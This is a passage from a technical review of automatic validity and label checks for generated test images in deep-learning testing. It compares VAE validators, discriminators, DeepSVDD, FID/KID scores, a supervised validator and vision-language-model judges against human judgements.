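Most of the MNIST errors are rejections of readable digits, often on the faintly grey backgrounds described in the opening section. DAIV rejected 59 of DLFuzz's 99 valid digits, while SelfOracle rejected none. The two VAEs have nearly the same design, so the difference probably comes from their scores and thresholds. DAIV's score heavily penalises reconstruction errors on pixels that rarely vary, and SelfOracle's threshold is lenient, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The study can't separate these explanations because the tools differ in both score and threshold.

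On SVHN, DAIV rejected 31 valid images generated by DeepXplore, while SelfOracle rejected only one. Riccio and Tonella attribute this to DAIV's second image set, CIFAR-10. DAIV's threshold is the point at which an image looks more like a CIFAR-10 photograph than a house number, and about half of DeepXplore's images were past it.

Both validators made the opposite error with Sinvad's ImageNet patchworks, accepting images in which people recognise nothing. A VAE trained on ImageNet can rebuild almost anything made of familiar edges, textures and colours, whether or not the pieces form an object. DAIV's threshold didn't help, because the VAE also rebuilt many of the celebrity faces well. The scores of the two image sets overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

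A stricter threshold would reject more patchworks and also more digits on grey, and a looser one would reject fewer of both. Tuning the threshold can therefore reduce one error while increasing the other, but it cannot remove both.

### Foreign images with a higher likelihood

The patchworks are an example of a more general weakness. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of generative model on one image set and measured the likelihood each model gave to images from another set. Their main model was Glow, which converts an image into coordinates through reversible steps. It can therefore calculate p(x) exactly, whereas a VAE gives only a lower bound.

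They report likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model uses to encode one pixel value. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |

A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) gave images of house numbers (SVHN) a much higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs. The difference was about 3,300 bits per colour image of 3,072 values. PixelCNN models and VAEs showed the same pattern. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than SVHN images.

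Nalisnick and colleagues offer an explanation based on variance. Suppose a simple model treats each pixel value as normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and this fits its training images exactly. Images from another source with the same mean but a variance of 0.5 lie nearer the centre, where the density is highest. Their average log-likelihood is therefore higher by 0.25 per value, or 768 for an image with 3,072 values. SVHN similarly has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller spread.

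Nalisnick and colleagues derive this result approximately for a restricted version of Glow, not for VAEs. Two further observations support it. Moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey raised its likelihood, and images of a single colour received the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the model trained on CIFAR-10.

This may also explain DAIV's reversed verdicts on DeepXplore's digits. DeepXplore's lighting change turned some seeds almost completely black. People can't read these images, but a VAE trained on digits with black backgrounds can probably rebuild them very well. This explanation is uncertain because DAIV and SelfOracle score only the reconstruction, not the full likelihood, and nobody has published which of the 18 images were black.

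Dola and colleagues knew of the anomaly and chose MNIST and SVHN because models trained on those sets had not shown it. Riccio and Tonella extended the approach to ImageNet, where Nalisnick and colleagues had already found the anomaly. A Glow model trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet's test images.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference, but Nalisnick and colleagues cite more promising results from two other groups. Choi and Jang combined an ensemble of models with a different score, and Hendrycks and colleagues included examples of outliers in training. Later proposals correct the likelihood itself, using likelihood ratios between two models, an adjustment for the input's complexity, or likelihood regret, a score designed for VAEs.

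*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) attributes misleading results on SVHN to a distribution mismatch. If the house numbers used to train a VAE differ systematically from those used to set its threshold, DAIV's threshold for SVHN is less well founded than an F-measure of 0.94 suggests.

All these remedies aim to better detect images from another distribution. Even a perfect detector would reject a clear digit on a grey background, because such a digit is unlike the MNIST training set. It would also accept a clean 6 whose expected label is 5. DAIV accepted all 74 of Sinvad's SVHN images with an agreed verdict, although only about six showed the expected digit.

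Riccio and Tonella therefore suggest training the VAE on images with faint noise added, which could stop it from rejecting digits because of a trace of grey. They also recommend giving the validators information about meaning, possibly collected from people, since reconstruction error alone does not depend on what an image shows.

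## Discriminators, feature distances and image-quality scores

Testers can check whether an image resembles real ones without reconstructing it. They can use a GAN's discriminator, which learned to tell real images from generated ones, or measure how close the image is to real images in a trained network's internal features. Neither method compares images pixel by pixel, so either might accept a clear digit despite a trace of grey.

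### What an ideal discriminator outputs

During training, the discriminator receives real and generated images and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that image x is real. Let p_d(x) be the density of the real data at x and p_g(x) the density of the generator's images there. The training loss is −log D(x) for a real image and −log(1 − D(x)) for a generated one, so x contributes on average

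−p_d(x) log D(x) − p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to D(x) is zero, which means p_d / D = p_g / (1 − D). The ideal discriminator therefore outputs

D*(x) = p_d(x) / (p_d(x) + p_g(x))

*Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) rearranges this result from the 2014 paper that introduced GANs to get the ratio p_d / p_g = D* / (1 − D*). A score of 0.8 means that the image is four times as common in the real data as in the generator's output.

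The score depends only on that ratio, so it can be high for an image that is extremely rare in the real data. If a generator reproduced the real data perfectly, the ideal score would be 0.5 for every image. The table gives some invented densities for a GAN trained on MNIST.

| Image | Real density | GAN's density | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean 5, labelled 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| A clean 6, labelled 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
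| A digit on faint grey, from a pixel editor | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 |
| A digit hidden by random pixels, from a pixel editor | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.99 |

The two edited images are equally rare among real digits. The GAN almost never produces either, but it produces the readable one 10,000 times as often, so the ideal discriminator rejects the readable image and accepts the unreadable one. A trained discriminator is even less reliable here. Its loss weights each image by p_d + p_g, so a mistake on an image that neither the real data nor the GAN produces barely affects training, and the score there depends mostly on how the network extrapolates.

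The two clean digits get the same score because the formula contains no label. Some discriminators take the class as a second input, including the one that Azadi and colleagues used for ImageNet. If the classes are equally common in both sources, the ideal output becomes p_d(x | y) / (p_d(x | y) + p_g(x | y)). Suppose the GAN sometimes generates a 6 when given the label 5, so the clean 6 has a density of 0.1 among its "5s" and 0.001 among real 5s. The score is then about 0.01, and the check detects the error. But if the 6 came from another generator and this GAN almost never generates a 6 for that label, both densities might be 0.001, and the score returns to 0.5. Even an ideal conditional discriminator therefore reliably detects only the label errors that its own GAN tends to make.

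### Discarding generated images by their score

Azadi and colleagues used the ratio to improve a GAN's output after training. If M is the largest value of p_d / p_g, their method keeps each image with probability

p_d(x) / (M · p_g(x))

With M = 20, for example, an image with a ratio of 2 has a 10% chance of being kept. Under ideal conditions, the kept images follow the real distribution exactly. In practice, M is unknown, so the program estimates it from 10,000 samples. On ImageNet, 98.9% of the samples then had less than a one in 10,000 chance of being kept, so Azadi and colleagues had to shift all the scores by a constant to retain a useful number of images.

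The first test of the method used artificial data, points in 25 small clusters on a grid. Filtering raised the share of points that fell near a cluster from 70% to 90%, and the filtered points still covered nearly all the clusters. A fixed cut-off that discarded the same share of points kept only 20 of the 25 clusters with a fully trained discriminator, and only 4 with a less trained one. Validators for test images normally use a fixed cut-off, so filtering can make a batch look cleaner by removing whole kinds of valid image.

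On ImageNet, the method raised the Inception Score from 62.36 to 76.08. This score is high when a pretrained classifier, Inception, assigns each image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes. Azadi and colleagues also found that the classifier recognised accepted images better than rejected ones, though a few images it could not classify had a high chance of acceptance.

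That helps somebody who wants attractive pictures, but a tester wants readable images that a classifier gets wrong. A filter that prefers images on which a classifier is confident may discard some of those. The researchers inspected the best and worst images themselves, but no other assessors took part. Azadi and colleagues suggest that the ideal critic for the method would be a human.

*Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) points out that rejection is also limited to selecting among images the generator already makes. Even that selection doesn't guarantee gains. For text generators, *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) reports that discriminator filtering did not improve the trade-off between quality and variety.

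### Discriminators inside test generators

DRFuzz, a test generator that compares an updated model with its earlier version, applies a series of edits to seed images and uses a GAN's discriminator to remove invalid results. The discriminator learned from real images and the GAN's own output, so its score is least informative for images from other generators, including DRFuzz's edited seeds.

*DiffGAN* (2024) presents a tool that searches a GAN's latent space for images on which two models disagree. The tool checks the results with the discriminator and then with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. An image passes the second check if its SSIM with the most similar real image is at least 40%. The researchers set this cut-off after labelling 1,000 generated images by hand and finding that the invalid ones scored below 40%.

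Three evaluators judged MNIST images from DiffGAN and DRFuzz without knowing which tool had made them. Deciding by majority vote, they rejected images that showed no digit, two digits or an even blend of two. In one setting, 91.25% of DiffGAN's images were valid, compared with 82.46% of DRFuzz's, so about one in six of the images that DRFuzz's discriminator accepted was invalid.

The comparison can't show how much either check contributed, because the tools also generate images differently and the evaluators judged only their final output. An unfiltered batch from each tool would have provided a baseline, and a batch of rejected images would have shown how many readable digits the filters discard. DiffGAN's SSIM check removes images that score below 40%, but 8.75% of its output was still invalid, so some invalid images must score at or above the cut-off. The cut-off probably held for the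 1,000 images, which the GAN generated without a search, but less well for images that a search had selected because two models disagreed about them.

### One sphere around the training data

Another approach uses no generator and models only the real images. Deep support vector data description (DeepSVDD) trains a network to map the training images to feature vectors that lie inside a small sphere. At test time, an image whose features fall outside the sphere counts as abnormal.

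*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) sets out the method. The centre c is the average of the features that the network gives the training images on an initial pass, and it stays fixed from then on. Training adjusts the network and the radius R to minimise

R² + (1 / νN) Σ max(0, ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R²)

where the sum covers the N training images, along with a penalty on large network weights. The first term keeps the sphere small, and the sum penalises images outside it. The tester sets ν, between 0 and 1, to balance the two. Increasing R² slightly costs that amount and saves 1/(νN) of it for every image still outside, so the costs balance when νN images are outside. With ν = 0.05, the sphere excludes about 5% of the training images. A simpler version has no radius and just minimises the average squared distance from c, which leaves the tester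 to choose a cut-off afterwards.

A network can satisfy the objective perfectly by giving every image the same features, c. The sphere then has radius zero and there are no errors, but the features no longer distinguish one image from another. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes preventing this collapse as a recurring question for such methods.

A varied image set causes a different problem. Suppose there are only two features, and pizzas and teddy bears form two discs of radius 1 whose centres are 20 units apart. The smallest circle that encloses both has a radius of 11, and the discs fill less than 2% of its area. With ten features, the share would be less than a ten-billionth. The point halfway between the classes is the centre of the circle, so it gets the best possible score, although the nearest training image is 9 units away. An image that is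 half pizza and half teddy bear could therefore be scored as the most normal.

Training reduces the gap by bringing both classes towards the centre, but this discards features that tell the classes apart and may not close the gap completely. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows a sphere learned by DeepSVDD that contains a large empty region. *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) also criticises stretching one sphere over separate groups, and proposes one sphere per class.

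*Multi-Class Deep SVDD* (2023) had already tried this for detecting unusual objects in astronomy, scoring each object by its distance to the nearest of several centres. This could stop images halfway between classes from scoring well, but the score still ignores the expected label, because a clean 6 is close to the centre for 6s whatever its label is supposed to be. A tester could instead measure the distance to the centre for the expected class. That would check label preservation, but it would also be a second classifier with its own errors. The original DeepSVDD can't be used this way because it doesn't use class labels, as *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) notes. The next section compares DeepSVDD's scores with human judgements.

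### Scores for a whole batch

Researchers who build generative models usually judge them with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) or the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). Both pass a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones through the Inception network and compare the features. FID summarises each batch by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together:

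FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A lower FID is better. On ImageNet, Azadi and colleagues' filter lowered the FID from 14.79 to 13.57 according to their results table, though their abstract gives 13.75.

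KID doesn't reduce a batch to a mean and a covariance. It uses a function k(a, b) that measures the similarity of two feature lists, normally (a·b / d + 1)³ for lists of length d, and calculates

KID = average k(r, r′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 × average k(r, g)

The averages are taken over pairs of real images, pairs of generated images and mixed pairs. If the batches come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. *DiffGAN* reports that KID is accurate even with few images and therefore complements FID.

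A batch can get a good score and still contain bad images. For example, if one feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among real images, two different batches of 1,000 can have the same FID. In the first, every image is slightly off, so the mean is 0.43 and the standard deviation is still 1, which gives an FID of 0.43² = 0.185. In the second, 900 images match the real distribution and 100 are meaningless, with a feature value of 3. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation 1.31, which also gives 0.185. A tester who accepted or rejected both batches on that score would be wrong about at least 100 images. The score also doesn't depend on the labels. If a generator turned 50 of its 5s into 6s and 50 of its 6s into 5s but kept their original labels, 100 labels would be wrong and the score could stay the same.

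FID doesn't help to judge a single image. One image has no spread, so Σ_g is zero and the formula becomes ‖x − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_r), where x is the image's feature vector. The last term is the same for every image, so the score only ranks images by their distance from the mean feature vector of the real images. This is the one-sphere test with fixed features. KID is undefined for a single generated image because calculating k(g, g′) requires a pair.

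The problem appears in *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026), a testing tool that estimates how well a model performs under combinations of changes, such as blur with higher contrast and a change of scale, each at six levels of severity. The tool assumes that engineers have chosen sensible changes, but the paper also proposes KID as a proxy for validity. A tester could set a cut-off and attribute errors on combinations with a higher KID to invalid images. For one image set, Arif and colleagues judged by eye that combinations with a KID up to about 0.06 generally produced valid images.

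On another set, however, some images were recognisable and others with the same KID score were not. Near the edge of validity, some images with a worse score were easier to identify than others with a better one. This is expected because KID gives one score to each combination of changes, and the same blur and darkening that make a dim photograph unrecognisable may leave a bright one recognisable.

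The tool also predicts the KID of combinations of three or four changes from the results for one or two. The average error was close to zero for three of the five benchmarks but about 0.1 for the other two, which is larger than the cut-off of 0.06. That cut-off may not suit those two benchmarks, and Arif and colleagues leave the choice of cut-off to people who know the application.

### Similarity to the seed

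Measures that compare one image with another can at least give each image its own score. For test generation, the natural choice is to compare each generated image with its seed. Pixel distance has the drawbacks described earlier. SSIM compares small patches of the two images, so a broken outline lowers the score much more than a slight overall brightening. The learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the two images' activations in several layers of a trained network, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look more alike. Despite its name, a higher LPIPS value means the images differ more.

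High similarity to a seed image is useful only if the seed image is good. Merabishvili and colleagues set strict limits on SSIM (0.95) and ℓ₂ distance (0.2) and required the classifier to be confident about the seed image, before any assessor saw the results. Without truncation, people still rejected about half of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that passed these checks. Some of the seed images may already have been poor, since a GAN had generated them and no person had checked them, so an altered image could closely resemble its seed and still be unreadable.

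Even with good seeds, the cut-off has to separate harmless changes from harmful ones. Tramèr and colleagues argue that only a perfect classifier could do this reliably, and their argument applies to SSIM and LPIPS as much as to pixel distance. Merabishvili and colleagues treat LPIPS as only an approximation of similarity in meaning. Testers of driving systems combine several such measures for edited scenes, as a later section discusses.

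### Realism in a VAE's image space

All of these checks are automatic substitutes for a person's sense that an image looks real. Kang and colleagues asked people, though indirectly, whether the images that Sinvad can reach through its VAE are realistic. They call an image realistic if a reasonable person would take it for a natural member of the dataset, which is closer to being valid and in-distribution than to looking like a photograph.

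In the survey described earlier, they treated people's confusion between two classes as a sign of realism and did not ask how realistic an image was. They reasoned that a search limited to realistic images has to find images that really lie between the classes.

The ratings support part of this. Sinvad's images were more confusing than those from the fast gradient sign method, the more confusing of the two pixel-based attacks, with a small to medium effect on both image sets. They were also less biased towards the seed's class. But the acceptability score, which is meant to expose meaningless images, hardly differed between the methods. On MNIST, the other pixel-based attack scored the same as real digits, slightly above Sinvad. On the EMNIST letters, Sinvad scored 6.55, slightly above the real letters at 6.44. Only the confusion score therefore supports the claim that Sinvad's images are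 more realistic.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this score measures confusion between two valid classes, not whether an image is valid. Their inference also assumes that the classifier performs well on realistic images. If the classifier misreads a clear 7, a search in a realistic space can return that 7, and people won't be confused by it. The image would be a true failure, the kind of result a tester wants, but it would lower Sinvad's confusion score.

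The VAE can also fail to preserve the label before the search begins, because Sinvad first encodes the seed and rebuilds it. With only one or two latent coordinates, VAEs rebuilt an unusual 7 as a 3, a 9 or a 4. Larger latent spaces mostly solved this for MNIST. On ten classes of ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, a classifier correctly classified 67.4% of the originals, 59.5% of the versions rebuilt by a large VAE and 32.6% of those rebuilt by a simple one. Some of this drop in accuracy may come from the classifier's sensitivity to blur rather than from changes people would notice.

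Kang and colleagues have a good reason to care about realism, because engineers want to know about failures that could happen in use, and carefully crafted noise is unlikely to reach a deployed system by accident. A realistic image suggests that the system could encounter something like it, but showing that the classifier was wrong also requires the right label.

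## Checks trained on human judgements, and vision-language models as judges

VAEs, discriminators and feature distances measure how closely an image resembles real ones, and researchers compare the results with human judgements only afterwards. Testers can instead train a network on human judgements, or ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Both methods can take into account what the image shows, but they check the label only if the people or the model are asked about it.

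### A network that learns valid from invalid

In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) trained a validator on the images and verdicts from Riccio and Tonella's survey. The survey's 80 ImageNet images were too few for training, so they extended that set to 480, with 120 from each of four generators, and recruited 96 more Mechanical Turk workers to judge them. They left out images on which the two assessors disagreed, as the survey had, so only 19 MNIST images and 70 SVHN images counted as invalid. All the seeds were again 5s or pizzas.

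The validator, DeepNaqqal, starts from VGG16, a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers replaced its output layer with one that classifies images as "valid" or "invalid" and froze the rest, so training adjusts only the new layer. Because the frozen layers already extract useful features from an image, a few hundred examples can be enough to learn which features go with a human judgement of "valid".

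A smaller version, also tried on the two digit sets, uses the architecture of the classifier under test, LeNet or All-CNN-A. On ImageNet the tested classifier is itself VGG16, so the validator relies on much the same features as the classifier that the images were made to fool, and it may make some of the same mistakes.

In the main experiment, the researchers used 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing, with the same mix of generators and verdicts in both parts. They chose the best model by cross-validation, training on seven eighths of the training images and checking on the remaining eighth, until each eighth had been used for checking. They repeated the whole procedure seven times.

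Because invalid images are scarce, DeepNaqqal groups the training images by generator and verdict, and tops up any group below a chosen size with slightly cropped, rotated, recoloured or sharpened copies. Each copy gets the same verdict as its original. DeepNaqqal keeps a copy only if the tested classifier still misclassifies it, because the validator will have to judge misclassified images.

This rule relies on the same assumption as test generators, that an altered copy of a valid image is still valid. Nobody checks that a barely readable 5 is still readable after cropping. A crop that removes part of the digit also makes a misclassification more likely, so the rule probably favours some copies that are labelled valid but no longer are. The effect may be small, since the changes are small.

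### Accuracy beside the baseline

The table gives the share of test images on which each validator agreed with people. DAIV and SelfOracle score an image by how well a VAE reconstructs it, and DeepSVDD scores it by its distance from the centre of the training data. The accept-everything figures come from the survey counts.

| Image set | Accept everything | DeepNaqqal (VGG16) | DAIV | SelfOracle | DeepSVDD | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
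|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96% | 98.0% | 67.7% | 83.4% | 82.6% | 66.7% | 77.7% | 78.2% |
| SVHN | 81% | 85.9% | 70.1% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% | 68.2% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet (extended) | Not published | 96.1% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 89.6% | 92.2% |

DeepNaqqal is the most accurate validator on all three sets. Maryam and colleagues report that it leads the next-best validator on MNIST, SelfOracle, by nearly 14%, but a baseline that accepts every image scores higher than SelfOracle. DeepNaqqal beats that baseline by two points on MNIST, or about three of the 143 test images, and by about five points on SVHN, or five or six of 110 images. The paper's text gives DeepNaqqal's lead over DeepSVDD on SVHN as 0.8%, but the accuracies it reports differ by 6.7 points. The smaller version of DeepNaqqal scored 97.2% on MNIST but only 76.9% on SVHN, below the baseline.

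These gains are small, but DeepNaqqal is the only validator in the comparison that beats the baseline on either digit set. The seven repetitions add little certainty about the gains because they all draw on the same 19 invalid digits.

For ImageNet, Maryam and colleagues don't report how many images people judged valid, so the baseline can't be calculated directly. But DAIV accepted every ImageNet image in the earlier study. If it did so again, its 94.7% is the baseline, and DeepNaqqal's gain is 1.4 points, or about two images.

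DeepSVDD's 68.4% on ImageNet is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The researchers attribute the score to DeepSVDD's single sphere, which fits a varied image set badly. But DeepSVDD scores between 74.1% and 100% on the individual generators, and no ordinary mixture of those images would average 68%. One of the two results probably comes from a different configuration.

### Generators that the validator has not seen

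A tester who adopts a new generator has no human verdicts on its images. To simulate this, the researchers trained DeepNaqqal on images from all the generators but one and tested it on images from the one left out. The next table compares the results with those of the baseline and the three vision-language models, which were not trained on any of these verdicts.

| Image set | Generator left out | Accept everything | DeepNaqqal | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
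|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 80.6% | 84.3% | 67.7% | 77.4% | 84.9% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96.0% | 46.5% | 26.3% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 100% | 97.9% | 44.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 98.9% | 98.9% | 31.9% | 88.3% | 93.6% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 100% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 93.8% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 76.5% | 86.8% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
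| SVHN | DLFuzz | 95.9% | 84.9% | 63.0% | 74.0% | 82.2% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 90.5% | 82.6% | 39.2% | 67.6% | 82.4% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 81.3% | 81.7% | 69.3% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 60.5% | 73.7% | 57.9% | 46.1% | 64.5% |

Averaged over the generators, DeepNaqqal scores 96.0% on MNIST and 81.9% on SVHN, while accepting every image scores 95.9% and 80.9%. So most of DeepNaqqal's advantage disappears when the generator is new.

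The SVHN average hides larger gains and losses on individual test generators. DeepNaqqal gains 13 points on DeepJanus and 10 on DeepXplore, which produce many unreadable house numbers, and loses 11 on DLFuzz and 8 on Sinvad, which produce few. The researchers note that DAIV, SelfOracle and DeepSVDD do better than DeepNaqqal on DLFuzz and Sinvad, and call this complementarity. But all three score exactly 95.9% on DLFuzz and 90.5% on Sinvad, the same as a program that accepts every image.

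MNIST is an extreme test of learning from few examples. Eighteen of its 19 invalid digits came from DeepXplore. With DeepXplore left out, only one invalid digit remained, and altered copies of it made up the rest of the "invalid" examples. Surprisingly, DeepNaqqal still beat the baseline by nearly four points, though that margin is only three or four digits out of 93.

On ImageNet, DeepNaqqal averaged 92.9% over unseen generators, slightly below DAIV's 93.9%. Sinvad's patchwork images were the hardest, and DeepNaqqal agreed with people on 77.3% of them, the same as DAIV. After training on some of Sinvad's images, it reached 86.3%, against DAIV's 77.8% on the same test images. Its score on DeepJanus's SVHN images rose from 73.7% to 94.4% after training on other DeepJanus images. Each of these tests uses only 20 to 30 images, but a 20-point gap is unlikely to be chance. A tester who can get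 a few dozen human judgements should therefore get them for images from the generator in use.

Nobody has shown that the validator works on other classes. A network trained only on images of altered pizzas has little basis for judging images of teddy bears.

Maryam and colleagues also cut the number of training labels in steps, down to a tenth. At that level, the VGG16 version lost 1.4 points of accuracy on MNIST, 3.3 on SVHN and 2.8 on ImageNet. They conclude that supervised validators remain effective with limited labels. The MNIST result is weak evidence for this, because a tenth of the training set is about 33 digits, of which one or two would be invalid, and a network that learned only to accept everything would lose just two points. On SVHN, accuracy with a tenth of the labels was about 82.6%, less than two points above the baseline.

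### Asking a vision-language model for a verdict

A vision-language model can be asked whether an image is valid without first being trained on verdicts. Maryam and colleagues gave each model an image and two pieces of text. The first defined validity for the image set, such as handwritten digits. The second, which was the same for every set, asked the model to decide whether the image was valid or invalid. A program converted each answer into a yes or no. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero.

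Including a few labelled examples in the prompt made the verdicts worse. The models tended to repeat the examples' labels whatever the new image showed.

GPT-5.1's worst result is on DLFuzz's digits. People had judged all 99 valid, but the model accepted only 26. These 73 false rejections account for about two thirds of its errors on MNIST. GPT-4o rejected 53 of the same digits. The researchers suggest that sets like MNIST and SVHN are under-represented in the models' training data. This doesn't fit the other results well, since GPT-5.1 accepted 90 of DeepJanus's 96 valid digits and 89 of Sinvad's 96, so it can evidently recognise MNIST digits. DLFuzz differs in the noise it adds, and the researchers asked the models whether each image was a *plausible* instance of the domain. A model could reasonably answer that a speckled digit is not a plausible MNIST image, but it would then be judging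 realism or closeness to the training data instead of readability. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing the prompt's wording.

The models also fail on different generators' images, so a tester can't assume that a model accurate on one generator's images will be accurate on another's. LLaVA, an open model, accepted 95 of DLFuzz's 99 digits but matched human judgements on fewer than a third of those from Feature Perturbations. GPT-4o matched human judgements on 47.7% of Sinvad's ImageNet images and GPT-5.1 on 70.5%.

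GPT-5.1 beat the baseline in two cases, DeepXplore's MNIST digits and DeepJanus's house numbers, by about four points each. Both batches contain many invalid images. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5.1 from 2025, and newer models may well do better on the same images, though they would still answer only the question in the prompt.

### A valid image with the wrong label

When a 5 turns into a clear 6, both assessors recognise a digit, so the image enters DeepNaqqal's training set as "valid" and the network learns to accept such images. Only the augmentation rule uses the expected label. The finished validator does not receive it, and the prompts for the vision-language models do not include it. A clear 6 labelled 5 therefore passes all of these checks.

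In Riccio and Tonella's data, valid images that had lost their label greatly outnumber invalid images. The reported label preservation rates imply that about 97 of the 459 valid MNIST images no longer showed a 5, while 19 images were invalid. On SVHN, about 182 of the 296 valid images had lost their label, while 70 images were invalid. Even a validator that always agreed with people about validity would have raised the share of true failures only from about 76% to 79% on MNIST and from 31% to 39% on SVHN.

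Training on label preservation with the same data would not have fixed this either, because every digit seed was a 5 and the network would only have learned to recognise 5s.

### Asking which class the image shows

A label check has to ask which class an image shows without naming the expected class, because naming it may bias a model as it can bias people. The check then compares the answer with the expected label. The answer options should also cover images that fit no class and images that fit two.

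*ACT as Human* (2025), a paper on using multimodal models to label data, includes a prompt that meets the first of these conditions. The prompt gives the model an image and a numbered list of classes, such as the ten in CIFAR-10, and asks for one number. This suits ordinary photographs, each of which belongs to some class. For generated images, the list would need a "none of these" option, since a model that must choose among ten classes will assign one even to a patchwork. A second prompt asks a model to estimate how likely the first answer is to be wrong, and a tester could use these estimates to decide which images to show to people.

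In *EquiSteer* (2026), a paper on fairness in image generation, GPT-4o assigned each of 600 generated images to a listed class or answered "uncertain". Two human annotators used the same wording and options. On gender and eyeglasses, GPT-4o agreed with each annotator at least 97.8% of the time. On race, which had five classes, it agreed with one annotator on about 95% of images and with the other on 83% to 86%, while the two annotators agreed with each other on only about 80%.

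This shows that a blind question can work on generated images, at least for attributes that are easy to see. The researchers also say that any comparison between classifiers would come out the same with GPT-4o's labels as with human ones. The race results support that less clearly. Two people disagreed on a fifth of those images, so the model's high agreement with one of them might mean only that it shares that person's labelling habits. The images also came straight from a generator, with no search to push them towards the border between two classes, where a label check for test images has to work.

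A larger choice of classes makes the task harder. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) asked GPT-4o to list every ImageNet class present in 2,972 difficult real photographs. About 34% of its answers were right according to labels that people had already corrected. Annotators then saw GPT-4o's answer among several others, in random order and without the source named, and could revise the labels. Against the revised labels, the model's accuracy rose to 55%. For about half of the images, the annotators accepted its answer as the only correct one or added it to the existing label. Seeing the suggestion might have swayed them, but part of the original disagreement was evidently human error. An image therefore deserves a second look, not automatic rejection, when a model disagrees with its expected label.

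### A judge that knows the expected answer

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) checks labels on images that a search selected, though for models that answer questions about a picture or match it to a caption. Its generator divides an image into a grid of cells, each pointing to an entry in a fixed codebook of visual elements. The generator replaces some of the most frequent entries and also rewrites the text. Whenever the tested model's answer changes, a second model, Llama-4-Maverick, acts as judge.

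The judge receives the original image and text with the correct answer, followed by the altered version. It classifies the correct answer as *preserved* or *changed*, classifies the new input as *invalid*, or abstains. A single verdict therefore covers both validity and label preservation while distinguishing between them. The judge receives the tested model's output only in a later, separate call, where it assesses whether that output is wrong. Duan and colleagues report a failure only if the first verdict is "preserved" and the second is "incorrect".

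The judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 changed answers as failures. It found that the correct answer had changed in 14.8% of cases, classified the input as invalid or abstained in 2.1%, and accepted the new answer as also right in 1.4%. When only the image had changed, it confirmed 86% to 92% as failures, depending on the task and model.

Graduate students then labelled samples of the judge's results without seeing its verdicts. Two students labelled each input, and a third settled disagreements. They agreed with 92.0%, 88.8% and 93.9% of the failures the judge had confirmed on the three tasks, and with 85% to 95% of the sampled rejections, which all came from inputs in which both image and text had changed. If about 90% of all rejections were right, including those for other inputs, then about 77% of the original changed answers were true failures, and filtering with the judge raised that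 share to 92% while discarding few true failures. The judge's overall accuracy would be about 92%, against 77% for accepting every changed answer as a failure. That gain over the baseline is much larger than any validator achieved on MNIST or SVHN, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

The judge is given the expected answer, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias it towards "preserved". The errors the students found included changes that the judge had missed. Giving the answer also helps, because the judge only has to decide whether a known answer still holds. Withholding it would remove the bias but would probably lead to more wrong answers on hard images. Testing both methods on a sample labelled by people would show which effect matters more, but *VLTest* does not include that comparison.

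The judge is also sometimes inconsistent. In 2.8% of the cases with altered images and text, it classified the correct answer as preserved but marked an output matching that answer as incorrect. *VLTest* rejects these cases as a precaution.

### Why the choice of judge matters

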